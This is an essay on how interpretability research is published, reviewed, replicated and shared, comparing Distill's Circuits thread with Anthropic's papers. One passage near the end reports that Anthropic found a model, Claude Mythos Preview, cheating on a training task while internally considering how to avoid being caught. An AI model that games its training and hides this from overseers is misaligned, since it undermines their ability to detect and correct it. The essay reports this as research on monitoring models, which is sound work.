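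The commentators disagreed more about what the results meant. The MIT team had made two versions of the mislabelled collection, one with random false labels and one with false labels that followed a fixed rule, so that every dog, for example, was labelled a cat. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suspected that the alterations might also add faint traces of features people can see, such as the shape of a cat's ears, and that the new network was learning from those. With random labels, he calculated that visible features could account for at least 23.5 points of the network's 88% accuracy. The editors' summary described this as "a little bit", which seems an understatement. He found no sign of the effect with the fixed rule, where the visible features of a dog always go with the label "cat", so a network that relied on them would get real dogs wrong. The MIT team replied that this was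 one of the main reasons they had made that version.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples that fooled one network but did not carry over to others, and a new network trained on them learned nothing useful. He also showed that adversarial examples can arise when the data contain no non-robust features at all. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that they had meant only to show that fixing bugs would not be enough, not to rule bugs out, though the title of their original paper could suggest otherwise. They listed ruling out bugs as a "non-claim", along with the idea that the data alone cause the problem, and promised to make both points explicit in the paper.

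Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, went further and left the images unaltered. He trained a network only on photographs that another model had misclassified, keeping the wrong labels, and it still learned to classify the original test images. He saw the MIT result as a special case of learning from a model's errors. The MIT team thought the two explanations were compatible. For example, a model might call a horse a frog because the background is green and frogs often sit on something green. A network trained on this mistake learns that green goes with frogs, which is useful.

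The comments also prompted new experiments. Reiichiro Nakano found that networks trained to resist adversarial examples were better at style transfer, which repaints a photograph in the style of an artwork. In response, Engstrom and colleagues measured how easily small changes to an image disturb each layer of several networks, and found that the steadier layers worked better for style transfer.

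Some commentators spent weeks on their replies, which few conference reviewers would do. The paper also passed conference review and appeared at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, that December. But we can learn little from the discussion about how ordinary papers would fare, because this paper was famous, with free code and a catchy title, and the editors had helped to choose the commentators. The editors hoped to run more discussions like it. However, a less exciting paper with an error might never attract commentators, and somebody has to decide which papers are important before the errors are known.

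### Comments on Anthropic's papers

Some of the papers on Anthropic's site end with a section called "Comments & Replications", which the team modelled on Distill's discussion article and the Circuits thread. The best example is *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), for which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues invited comments from outsiders already studying the same subject. They also published two replications, one by Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and one by Tom Lieberum, a master's student at the University of Amsterdam.

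Olsson and colleagues had also asked for comments privately, and they thank 14 people for detailed correspondence that clarified their thinking. Three of the 14, Dan Hendrycks, Andrew Ilyas and Aleksander Madry, had taken part in Distill's 2019 discussion. The group also includes Jacob Steinhardt of UC Berkeley, who three years later co-wrote a paper disputing the main conclusion people had drawn from this one. A journal would struggle to assemble reviewers of this calibre. However, readers can't see what the reviewers objected to, or whether any of them thought the paper claimed too much.

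The site does not require invited comments. Its first paper also has a "Comments & Replications" section, but Olah, a co-author, wrote its only two entries, a summary of follow-up research and the correction to the faulty diagram. Another co-author, Nanda, is unusually frank in *A Walkthrough of A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, a three-hour recording in which he reads the paper aloud and says which parts he thinks replicate and which he thinks are a waste of time. The recording is useful to readers, but it does not replace a critic with no stake in the paper.

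### What the induction-heads paper claimed

The site's first paper described induction heads in the tiny models it studied. These heads complete repeated sequences by copying what came next last time. Olsson and colleagues asked whether they also explain in-context learning, a model's ability to get better at a task from the text in its prompt, without further training.

They needed a way to measure in-context learning. A model's loss on a token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss means a better prediction. Their score was

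(average loss at the 50th token) − (average loss at the 500th token).

A higher score means the model gains more from having read more text. The score was below 0.15 early in training, then rose over a short stretch to about 0.4 and stayed there, in both small and large models. At 0.4, the model gives the correct token roughly 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50, on a geometric average.

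Induction heads formed during the same period, when the model's overall loss had a visible bump. Olsson and colleagues illustrated the change with the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*. Models got much better at predicting the end of "The Dursleys" when the phrase was repeated, but worse at predicting "Potter" after "Mrs", because "Mrs" had been followed by "Dursley" both times before.

Two things that happen together may have a common cause, so the team also changed the models to test the link. One-layer models never develop induction heads, because they have no lower layer to record the preceding tokens. When the team altered the design so that a head could use this information by itself, one-layer models acquired in-context learning and deeper models acquired it earlier. The team also removed heads one at a time from small trained models, and the in-context learning score fell sharply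 when they removed induction heads. In small models without neurons, almost all of the in-context learning seemed to come from these heads.

The researchers could not test every head in their largest models. Larger models have more heads, and each head takes more computation to test, so the total computation grows as the 1.33 power of the model's size. A model ten times larger takes about 21 times as much computation to test. For large models they relied on the timing and on a few individual heads that did something more complex than copying. One head in a 40-layer model helped to translate between English, French and German by attending to the matching word in the earlier sentence.

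Olsson and colleagues graded their own evidence for each version of the claim:

| Claim | Small models without neurons | Small models with neurons | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads do some of the in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They do most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

Few machine learning papers state the weak points of their argument this clearly. The team wrote that they wanted to establish a norm of reporting indirect evidence "even when it is not fully conclusive". They also warned that the way models learn from context might change later in training, even if the score stayed the same.

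### What the two commentators replicated

Scherlis and his colleagues at Redwood reliably found induction heads in two-layer models without neurons. To test whether they understood the mechanism, they replaced what each head attended to with a simplified rule and compared the resulting loss in performance with the loss from removing the head entirely. For the induction head's partner in the layer below, an exact version of its rule recovered 99% of the lost performance.

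The rule for the induction head itself, that it attends to the first token and to exact matches, recovered about 65% of the head's effect. Adding matches on two tokens in a row recovered another 10%. About a quarter remained unexplained, even in a two-layer model, the kind researchers understand best.

Lieberum looked in larger models that anyone can download. In GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, he found heads that seemed to be induction heads by the paper's definition, mostly starting around the middle layers, and he put an interactive page online where readers could check. One was in layer 21 of GPT-2 XL. When he repeated a paragraph of *Harry Potter*, this head attended, for almost every token, to the token that had followed its earlier copy. He also questioned the team's side speculation about how much text a model needs to see at once before induction heads form. He found that four tokens were enough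 on artificial data, and suspected that the answer depended more on the data than on the model.

The two replications were done by people outside the company and appeared on the same page as the original paper. They showed that induction heads exist in other people's models and work roughly as described. Neither tested the paper's boldest suggestion, that these heads do most of the in-context learning in large models. A reader who saw "Replication" twice at the bottom of the page might easily have assumed that this had been tested too.

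### The 2025 test

Other researchers took up the question over the next few years. *What Needs to Go Right for an Induction Head?*, published at the ICML conference in 2024, called the evidence for induction heads robust but said that researchers knew little about why a model forms several of them or how they depend on one another. Meanwhile, two groups had found a different kind of head that might explain in-context learning. If a prompt contains several pairs of opposites, such as "hot, cold", certain heads produce a pattern of activity that seems to stand for the task "give the opposite". Researchers can extract this pattern, called a function vector, and add it to the model's activity while it processes a prompt with no examples, and the model often still does the task.

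Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 openly available models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To score a head for induction, they gave the model the same 50 random tokens twice in a row and measured how strongly the head, at each repeated token, attended to the token that had followed its first occurrence. To score it as a function-vector head, they scrambled the answers in a prompt's examples, replaced the head's activity with its average from intact prompts, and measured how far this restored the right answer.

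In seven of the 12 models, the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score had no heads in common. In the other five, they overlapped by 5 to 15%. But heads that scored highly on one measure tended to score fairly highly on the other too. The typical function-vector head ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction.

This correlation probably misled earlier researchers. When Yin and Steinhardt removed the top induction heads, the models got noticeably worse at learning tasks from ten examples, as previous studies had found. They then repeated the test but kept any induction heads that were also among the top function-vector heads. In models with over a billion parameters, removing induction heads now did about as much damage as removing heads at random. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still did a lot of damage,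 and the difference grew with the size of the model. The two kinds mattered about equally only in the smallest model.

The results also depended heavily on the definition of in-context learning. Yin and Steinhardt measured how often models answered correctly after seeing a few examples, which is what most researchers mean by the term. When they instead used the 2022 paper's score, based on the 50th and 500th tokens, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, although the gap narrowed as models grew. The 2022 paper had distinguished the two ideas and used the broader one, but many researchers cited it as an account of learning from examples.

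Yin and Steinhardt also followed seven of the models through training. Induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 steps, and function-vector heads at about 16,000. Many function-vector heads had started out as induction heads. This may be because induction is an easy first version of a harder skill, or because some heads perform both functions and look less like induction heads as they take on other work. Yin and Steinhardt preferred the first explanation, because heads that scored low for induction still turned out to be important. Olah has written on the Alignment Forum that he thinks most induction heads are at least primarily induction heads, though some may also do other things.

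The boldest version of the 2022 claim was wrong, or at least badly incomplete, for learning from examples in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Olsson and colleagues' largest models were bigger than this, and outsiders could not test them. The small-model results have held up well. Olsson and colleagues had also marked "most of it, in large models" as their weakest claim and warned that the mechanism might change during training, which is roughly what Yin and Steinhardt found.

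Three years passed before anyone ran the test that separated the two kinds of head. I suspect conference reviewers would not have prevented the delay, since nobody had described function-vector heads in 2022 and the experiments on large models would have been too expensive to demand. But an independent editor might have asked for a plain statement near the top that the score did not measure learning from examples.

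### Testing a method on a known answer

Labs and outside researchers have replicated each other's work. In 2022 Lee Sharkey, Beren Millidge and Dan Braun, then at the AI company Conjecture, posted early results from sparse autoencoders. The method worked on simulated data but struggled on real models. *Replication Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, a forum post by another group, reproduced the results on simulated data and came with new code, because Conjecture's was proprietary. According to the post, Trenton Bricken at Anthropic had also replicated the work. Bricken was later the first author of *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's first full paper on the method.

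Goodfire's test of circuit tracing was more demanding because it compared the method's answer with one other researchers had already found. In 2023 Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien had studied how GPT-2 Small completes the sentence about the war that began in 1711, and others like it. They found neurons that make years before the starting date less likely and later years more likely, whatever the starting date is. If circuit tracing works, it should find something similar.

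The Goodfire team trained the method's main component, a stand-in network built from readable features, on 100 million tokens of web text. The network had 589,824 features and, by their measures, was about as accurate as Anthropic's. They traced one prompt, picked out the features that had the largest effect on the ten most likely answers, and varied the starting year to see how each feature behaved.

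They did find features for larger numbers, including one that responded to later dates even when a date was in Roman numerals. Hanna and his colleagues had found neurons that handled any starting year, but the features covered starting years less consistently. One worked only for starting years between 6 and 14, and favoured answers from about 10 to 30. The most influential feature promoted larger numbers whatever the starting year.

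Goodfire concluded that the results validated the method's ability to find interesting structure, but suggested that it divides up a computation differently from the network. Even though the researchers hand-picked the clearest features from a single prompt in a small model, the method's account still differed somewhat from the known one. In a model like Claude, there is usually no known answer to compare it with.

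### The critics

Academic researchers were already complaining about the field's standards of evidence before the induction-heads dispute. In *Toward Transparent AI* (2022), a survey of more than 300 works, Tilman Räuker, Anson Ho, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argued that interpretability researchers too often judged an explanation by whether it seemed right. The survey called for benchmarks and for tests of whether a method helps engineers find and fix faults in a network.

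Casper developed the argument in 2023 in *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, a series of posts on the Alignment Forum. He thought mechanistic interpretability relied too heavily on toy problems and hand-picked examples, and that the AI safety researchers doing it were isolated from the rest of the field and kept renaming old ideas. One of his examples was superposition, which overlaps with older work on "disentangling" what a network represents.

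Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe trace the history of this isolation in *Mechanistic?* (2024). Researchers in natural language processing had studied the insides of language models for years before Anthropic's site opened. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe a separate community that developed alongside them, with its own vocabulary and places to publish, and often little awareness of the earlier work. By their account, "mechanistic" sometimes means that a study makes causal claims about a network, and sometimes only that its author belongs to that community.

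Anthropic's team would dispute some of this. *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, an opinion piece Anthropic posted in March 2024, argues that qualitative work may be more central to interpretability than to other fields. The charge of ignoring earlier research is less fair to the long papers than to the informal notes. Olsson and colleagues discuss earlier studies of attention in translation and of whether different networks learn the same features, and say where published experiments seem to conflict with their hypothesis.

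However, the induction-heads case supports the critics on measurement. For three years researchers used one phrase for two different abilities, and a shared benchmark would probably have exposed the confusion sooner. The case also shows the two communities correcting each other. Yin and Steinhardt, who work at a university, took their definition of induction heads from Anthropic's papers and measured them with software that Neel Nanda, a former member of Anthropic's team, had helped write.

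### How reliable is conference review?

The comparison with formal review depends on how good formal review is. NeurIPS has tested this twice by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees, neither of which knew which papers were duplicates.

In 2014 the committees disagreed about 43 of 166 papers, or 26%. That figure understates how much their acceptances differed, because most submissions are rejected and even committees choosing at random would agree on many rejections. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected about half, compared with about three-quarters if they had chosen at random. The conference repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. The committees disagreed about 23% of them, and again about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second run.

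Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, later checked how often the papers had been cited. After seven years, reviewers' scores correlated with citation counts for the rejected papers but not for the accepted ones. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the process was good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

These experiments measure whether reviewers agree, not whether they catch mistakes, but they still weaken any claim that a conference would have settled the argument about induction heads. Conference review mainly filters out weak work. Anthropic's site has no outside filter, so readers depend on the team's own judgement about what is good enough to post.

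### Which lab papers later went through review?

Anthropic put *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* on arXiv on 24 September 2022, six months after it appeared on the company's site. This made the paper easier to find and cite, but arXiv does not peer-review papers. In 2025 Yin and Steinhardt still cited it as a preprint, and cited the site's first paper as an article in the *Transformer Circuits Thread*.

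Other labs have sent similar work to conferences. OpenAI's *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* appeared at ICLR in 2025, and Google DeepMind's paper on gated sparse autoencoders appeared at NeurIPS in 2024 under a revised title. Both propose or compare methods and report scores, as conference papers often do, and a long study of one model's internals fits that format less well.

Formal review of Anthropic's best-known papers has mostly been indirect. It happens when outsiders submit work that builds on or tests those papers. The reviewers assess the new paper, and nobody is obliged to amend the old one. Anthropic's page for the induction-heads paper has a change log, which the paper's authors can update whenever they choose.

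## What can outsiders see, reuse and contribute to?

Yin and Steinhardt could test the induction-heads claim because they could download 12 language models and examine their internals. Nobody outside Anthropic can do that with Claude. Besides reading a paper, outsiders may want to copy its text and diagrams, run its code on the model it describes, or join the research.

Distill was free to read, and so is Anthropic's site. The other three kinds of access have changed since 2021, but not all for the worse.

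### Copying text and diagrams

Distill required authors to release their articles under a Creative Commons licence, CC-BY. Anyone could use a diagram in a lecture or textbook, or translate a whole article, as long as they credited the authors. The source files were on GitHub, so people could also see how a diagram was made and adapt it.

Anthropic states no reuse licence on its site's front page. Without a licence, copyright law generally lets readers reuse work only under narrow exceptions, such as quoting a passage to discuss it. Anthropic would probably agree to most requests from teachers, but they have to ask, and a cautious publisher will want permission in writing.

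Outsiders now have clearer permission to build on some of the team's methods than to reprint the figures that explain them. Anthropic has released several of the team's tools as open source. Anyone can also download a set of ready-made *Jacobian Lens* files from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and use them to read a model's internal state. The files were made with Anthropic's library and carry the MIT licence, which permits almost any use.

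### A Circuits thread article

An article such as "Curve Detectors" gave outsiders access to nearly all the material behind it. The model it studied, InceptionV1, also belonged to a company, but Google had made it public, so readers could examine the same ten neurons. The article's source was on GitHub, and readers could regenerate many of the figures with notebooks that ran in the browser.

Distill's editors used the term "active reproducibility" for publishing notebooks that readers could run without any setup. Many researchers already posted their code, but getting it to run could take a reader days. The editors described how a reader could go from reading an article to operating a diagram, then open the notebook behind it, and finally run a new experiment, which sometimes took only minutes. Readers also proposed changes to the articles themselves, from typo corrections to thorough edits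 of the whole text.

This openness depended on the choice of model as well as on the journal. Distill's submission rules did not require authors to study a public network, but its reviewers scored how easily others could repeat or refute the results, so a paper on a closed model would have lost marks.

### Scaling Monosemanticity

In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (21 May 2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues reported extracting millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a model that Anthropic was then selling. Some features responded to famous people or cities, and others to deception or security flaws in code.

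The method is public in some detail. A sparse autoencoder takes the model's activity at one point, a long list of numbers **x**, and approximates it as

**x** ≈ **b** + *f*₁**d**₁ + *f*₂**d**₂ + … + *f*ₙ**d**ₙ,

where each **d** is a fixed direction that stands for one feature, each *f* is how strongly that feature is active, and **b** is a constant. Training rewards an accurate approximation and penalises large values of *f*, so that only a few features are active at a time. Templeton and colleagues trained three versions, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In each of them, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and together these accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activity.

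"Scaling Monosemanticity" also reports failures. In its largest sparse autoencoder, 65% of the features, about 22 million of 34 million, never fired on a sample of ten million tokens.

Outsiders therefore have the equation, the training settings and the results, but not **x**, Claude's internal activity, which only Anthropic can record. They can train an autoencoder on a different model and see whether it also produces readable features, but they can check whether feature 31,164,353 in the largest version really responds to the Golden Gate Bridge only by looking at the examples that Anthropic chose to put online. There are many of these, and clicking on a feature's number brings up a larger sample that the team drew at random.

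One reader tried to work from those examples. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, an essay posted on a mirror of LessWrong, argues that Anthropic's team named features after the passages that excited them most, although a feature may mean something else when it fires weakly, as it usually does. The critic asked Anthropic to show in the feature browser what share of a feature's activity falls in each range of strength, so that readers could see whether the passages behind a label were typical or a tiny minority. The critic could have worked this out alone for a feature of InceptionV1, but had to ask Anthropic for Claude's features.

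### Circuit tracing

The papers published on 27 March 2025 gave outsiders more to work with. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) described the method and tested it on a small 18-layer model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The method replaces the model's neurons with a stand-in made of readable features, called a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the model's activity at one layer and can write to every later layer. For a single prompt, the software then draws a graph of which features influenced which. The influence of feature *s* on feature *t* is

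*A* = *a* × *w*,

where *a* is how active *s* was and *w* is the strength of the connection between them on that prompt. Even a short prompt can produce millions of these connections, so the software prunes the graph. With the team's usual settings, this removes about nine-tenths of the features and keeps roughly 80% of the influence on the answer.

The reliability of such a graph depends partly on how closely the stand-in follows the real model. On a test that left out the easiest words, the best stand-in for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original about half the time. The team corrects the remaining error separately for each prompt, but warns that even a corrected stand-in may reach the same answer in a different way. To check the graphs, they switched off features in the real model and compared the effects with the graphs' predictions. The correlation over 20 prompts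 was 0.72, which is good but leaves room for wrong explanations, and readers cannot repeat this check on Haiku.

Outsiders can repeat Anthropic's circuit tracing on other models. Ameisen and colleagues shared the code for their interactive graphs, instructions for training a transcoder and step-by-step pseudocode for the pruning. Nine weeks later, on 29 May, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a complete library that works on models anyone can download, starting with Google's Gemma-2-2b and Meta's Llama-3.2-1b. Neuronpedia hosted a version that let readers trace a prompt in a web browser without writing code. Users can also change a feature's strength and see how the model's answer changes.

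By that August, people had made more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia, according to Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, a group from five organisations. Given the words "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", Gemma first activated features for Texas and then features for saying "Austin", though some paths went straight from Dallas to Austin. The Anthropic team had reported this kind of multi-step reasoning in Haiku. But Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues also found that small models tended to have less "exciting" behaviours to explain, and that in many cases a graph contained too much unexplained error for anyone to follow the important steps.

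The table compares what an outsider gets in the three cases.

| | Circuits thread article | *Scaling Monosemanticity* | Circuit-tracing papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 2020 to 2021 | 21 May 2024 | 27 March 2025 |
| Main model | InceptionV1, public | Claude 3 Sonnet, closed | Claude 3.5 Haiku, closed |
| Released | Article source and notebooks | Method, training settings and a feature browser | Training guidance, pruning pseudocode and interface code; a full library in May 2025 |
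| Withheld | Little that matters | The model and its size, the autoencoders, units on some plots | The model and the transcoders trained on it |
| What an outsider can rerun | Most experiments, on the same network | The method, on another model | The method, on another model, with a ready-made tool |

Anthropic has since shortened the wait for tools. In May 2026, it released *Natural Language Autoencoders* with code and a demonstration on several open models. It did the same that July with its paper on a "global workspace" in Claude, and also published comments it had invited from outside experts. Someone soon tried the new technique on GPT-2, an old and freely available model, and described the attempt in *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*.

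However, the most important findings are still about models whose internals outsiders cannot access. Anthropic's researchers used natural language autoencoders to study Claude Mythos Preview and reported that, while cheating on a training task, it was internally thinking about how to avoid being caught. The finding is a little easier to believe because it embarrasses the company. But nobody outside Anthropic can repeat it, and a demonstration on Gemma cannot show whether the researchers interpreted Claude's activity correctly.

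### The reasons for withholding

Templeton and colleagues cited safety and competition as their reasons for keeping Claude 3 Sonnet closed, not reporting its size, leaving the units off some plots and using a simplified tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens).

The competitive reason is that training a large model costs a lot, and rivals could copy a downloadable one or learn from its design. The safety argument is that some details would help others build powerful systems, and that anyone with a model's weights can remove its safeguards. Another argument, which Templeton and colleagues do not make in explaining their decision, is security. Letting outsiders examine a model's weights directly creates more places from which someone might steal them, and the company cannot take back a stolen copy.

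These are good reasons not to publish the weights of a leading model. They are weaker reasons for leaving units off a plot, which clearly benefits the company but has no obvious safety benefit. They are also weak reasons for refusing the figure requested in the essay on *Scaling Monosemanticity*, since knowing the share of a feature's activity in each range would not help a thief build Claude.

Critics have mostly asked Anthropic to be more open without releasing Claude. When the company published natural language autoencoders for open models, a commenter on instagraham's post *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), on a mirror of the discussion site Hacker News, was pleased to see it "finally engage" with people who work on open weights. The commenter said the release covered versions of Qwen, Gemma and Llama with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. Another replied that the makers of Qwen,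 a family of Chinese models, deserved credit for already releasing an interpretability toolkit for their own models.

A lab that shares the weights of some of its models can release its tools with them, so outsiders can check the published results directly. Anthropic has no open-weight models, so its researchers have to demonstrate their methods to outsiders on other companies' models.

### Tools from elsewhere

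Before 2025, researchers outside the labs often built their own tools. Anthropic had described Garcon, its software for inspecting large models, but had not released it. In the introduction to TransformerLens, Neel Nanda writes that he built the library because, after he left Anthropic's team and began independent research, he became "extremely frustrated by the state of open source tooling".

TransformerLens lets a researcher run a language model, save any of its internal activity, and edit or delete parts of that activity during the run. Nanda wanted researchers to see the result of an experiment as soon as possible after thinking of it, so that research would feel like play. Distill's editors had hoped for the same from their notebooks. Yin and Steinhardt used TransformerLens to measure induction heads.

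OpenAI shared part of its work in June 2024 with *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*. Its researchers trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4, which is closed, and released their training code along with autoencoders for open models. Gabriel Goh, who had written for Distill and the Circuits thread, co-wrote the paper. As with Anthropic's work, outsiders could reuse the method but not reproduce the main result.

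Google DeepMind went further with Gemma Scope, a collection of autoencoders and similar tools for Gemma, its family of downloadable models. Training these tools takes a lot of computing power, and the release spared other groups much of it. Even Anthropic's public graphs of Gemma use transcoders from this project. In early 2026 Neuronpedia added Gemma Scope 2, which covers the newer Gemma 3. Deng and Jin used it for *The Connectome of a Large Language Model*, so they did not have to train transcoders first. They took 16,384 features per layer from it, recorded which of them tended to fire together over a million tokens of text, and analysed the result with methods neuroscientists use on brain networks.

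Neuronpedia has become the main public place for these tools. It made its code open source on 31 March 2025 and released four terabytes of data at the same time. It announced its first collaboration with Anthropic that June, and it has also worked with Google DeepMind. In June 2026 its users could browse more than 36,000 attention heads from 37 models. In August it released interp-engine, which it describes as a fast, standardised way to run interpretability experiments, and in October it announced a project with the MIT Media Lab.

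Distill never had a tool that let readers type in a sentence and trace how a network handled it. OpenAI Microscope didn't either, though visitors could look at pictures of neurons there.

Outsiders have also extended the methods beyond their original uses. According to Neuronpedia, Anthropic's circuit-tracing library stopped being limited to a short list of models in January 2026, although users must still prepare some of the parts for a new one. *CLT-Forge* (2026) is an independent library for training cross-layer transcoders, and a German ministry and several foundations helped fund it. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) adapts circuit tracing to models that handle both pictures and text, though people still have to work out the final circuit by hand.

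*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) traces circuits in OLMo, using a transcoder trained on text from Dolma, a public dataset that OLMo's developers built to train their models. Because Dolma is public, a researcher who finds an odd feature in OLMo can search the dataset for text that might have caused it. Even the Circuits thread rarely made this possible, because its articles mostly covered the network's weights and its responses to images, and did not trace features back to particular training examples.

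Access to models and tools has improved a great deal since 2021 for researchers willing to use open models. In 2020 an outsider could check a Circuits article completely, but it was about an image classifier that was already six years old. Outsiders now have better tools for many more models, but they still cannot check the claims that matter most to the public, which are about the systems people use.

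### Taking part

Distill was more open to participation, at least formally. Newcomers to the Circuits thread could ask on its Slack channel for a small project to start on. Distill credited all the participants in the thread in alphabetical order, including the two from outside OpenAI, Ben Egan and Swee Kiat Lim.

In 2017, Olah warned on his blog, colah, that organisational blogs exclude outside collaborators and often play down individual contributors. Anthropic's site now has enough papers to test both claims.

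The first has largely come true. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) lists 24 authors, and *Scaling Monosemanticity* lists 26. The two March 2025 papers share the same 27 authors. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) lists 11. Slides by Liang (2026) summarising the July 2026 paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, list 16. All 131 bylines on these six papers are credited to Anthropic, though many people appear several times, so the number of different authors is much smaller. *Toy Models of Superposition* is an exception, with a co-author from Harvard, but the six papers include most of the site's best-known work since then.

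The second prediction has not come true. The papers list every author by name at the top, mark the core contributors, and give an email address for one of them. Some also explain who did what. A junior researcher at Anthropic gets at least as much visible credit as a Distill author did.

One way outsiders have gained access is by joining Anthropic. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski built the company's open library while they were on the Anthropic Fellows programme. Hanna's earlier study of GPT-2 Small gave Goodfire the known answer it compared with circuit tracing. Piotrowski and Subhash Kantamneni are both co-authors of the July 2026 paper. Kantamneni had earlier found that language models store numbers in a spiral and add them using trigonometry. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues used that result to show a weakness in circuit tracing, whose graphs miss the spiral and show something more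 like a lookup table. Recruitment like this helps the research and the people recruited, but it also means that some of the outsiders best able to criticise Anthropic's work end up on its staff.

Others contribute as commentators. Anthropic published responses to the July 2026 paper from outsiders such as the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, a group of four that included the philosophers Patrick Butlin and Robert Long, and Nanda, who now leads a team at Google DeepMind and repeated some of the findings on an open model. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) describes several rounds of discussion with Jack Lindsey while the paper was still changing, partly because of their questions. It sets the passages about later results in a different typeface, so readers can see what the exchange added. This influence is more visible than that of most peer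 review. But Anthropic chose whom to invite, whereas anyone could propose an article for the Circuits thread.

The widest collaboration so far was an August 2025 article on circuit tracing, published on Neuronpedia rather than Anthropic's site. Its 18 authors came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode Research, which runs Neuronpedia. In this case, Olah seems to have been right that people from rival organisations need neutral ground, although the Distill editors had abandoned that argument by 2021. The tools have also brought back some of Distill's habits. Anthropic asks users of its library to report problems as GitHub issues, and Lin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, invited Neuronpedia's readers to contribute to that project.

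### Keeping the work available

Distill gave its articles DOIs and registered the journal with the Library of Congress. It also took over each published article's repository "for preservation", so the files would survive even if an author deleted their copy.

The difference shows in other people's reference lists. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) cites "Zoom In" with a volume, an issue, an article number and a DOI, but gives only a web address for *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) cites *Biology* as a "Web page" retrieved on 3 July 2025 and lists its authors in the order used in *Circuit Tracing*, with Ameisen first. This is an easy mistake, because the same 27 people published both papers on the same day. Reference software can fetch the correct details from a DOI, but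 here someone apparently had to enter them by hand.

An article with a DOI still needs somebody to keep it online, and Distill no longer has active editors to do this. The journal's better protection is that its files are public and its licence lets anyone republish them. If the website disappeared, a university library could put the articles back up without asking permission.

Access to Anthropic's papers depends more on the company. Some, including the one on induction heads, are also on arXiv, which protects the text. Web archives can save copies of the pages, though large interactive displays are harder to capture. The feature browsers are most at risk of being lost because they contain data from models that only Anthropic can run, so nobody outside could rebuild the one for Claude 3 Sonnet if the company took it down.

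## Who reads this work, and who explains it?

Distill and Anthropic's site are both free to read, but their authors wrote for different people. Distill's editors wanted articles that students of machine learning could follow, and they published explanations of other people's discoveries alongside new results. Anthropic's team writes *Circuits Updates* for "researchers working actively in this space".

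### Momentum, explained and assumed

Both have published something about momentum, a standard technique for training neural networks. Ordinary training works out which small changes to the weights would reduce the network's error fastest, moves the weights a little that way, and repeats. With momentum, each step also keeps some of the previous movement:

*z* ← *βz* + *g*

*w* ← *w* − *αz*

Here *w* is the weights, *g* is the slope of the error, *z* is the accumulated movement, *α* is the step size, and *β* sets how much of the old movement carries over. If *β* is 0.9, a slope measured ten steps ago still counts for 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of what it did at first.

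Gabriel Goh's interactive Distill article *Why Momentum Really Works* explains momentum through eigenvalues, which here measure how sharply the error curves in different directions. Specialists understand momentum this way, but many people who use the technique don't. Distill's editors praised Goh in 2018 for putting into a diagram the kind of intuition that teachers usually share with students at a whiteboard. While building the diagram, Goh also saw effects of momentum on the eigenvalues that he had not expected.

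In the April 2024 *Circuits Updates*, Anthropic's researchers listed their settings for training sparse autoencoders. The list includes "beta1=0.9", the momentum setting in a common training algorithm called Adam, but they didn't explain it or use the word "momentum". The intended readers didn't need an explanation, and a rival group about to train its own autoencoder could use the settings right away. The researchers also pointed out the change they thought had helped most, a new form of the penalty that keeps most features inactive, and said they had not tested every choice separately.

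The comparison makes Distill look better than it should, because a list of settings was not written to teach. However, Anthropic's full papers are also hard to read. Nanda called the site's first paper "very long and dense and at times confusing", although it is his favourite of the papers he has worked on.

The updates explain things mostly to readers who already know the earlier papers. In the April 2024 issue, Chris Olah returned to an algorithm from the first paper because the team had never said why it worked. Five of his colleagues summarised research by other groups, which is the nearest the updates come to Distill's expository articles. Their summary of a paper on "sparse feature circuits" criticises the paper's method well, but is written for readers who know what a residual stream is.

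In 2018, Distill's editors worried that their high standards discouraged authors from sharing early results, and they wanted a way to publish them. Anthropic's team found one with its updates, by writing for colleagues and claiming very little.

### Counting the readers

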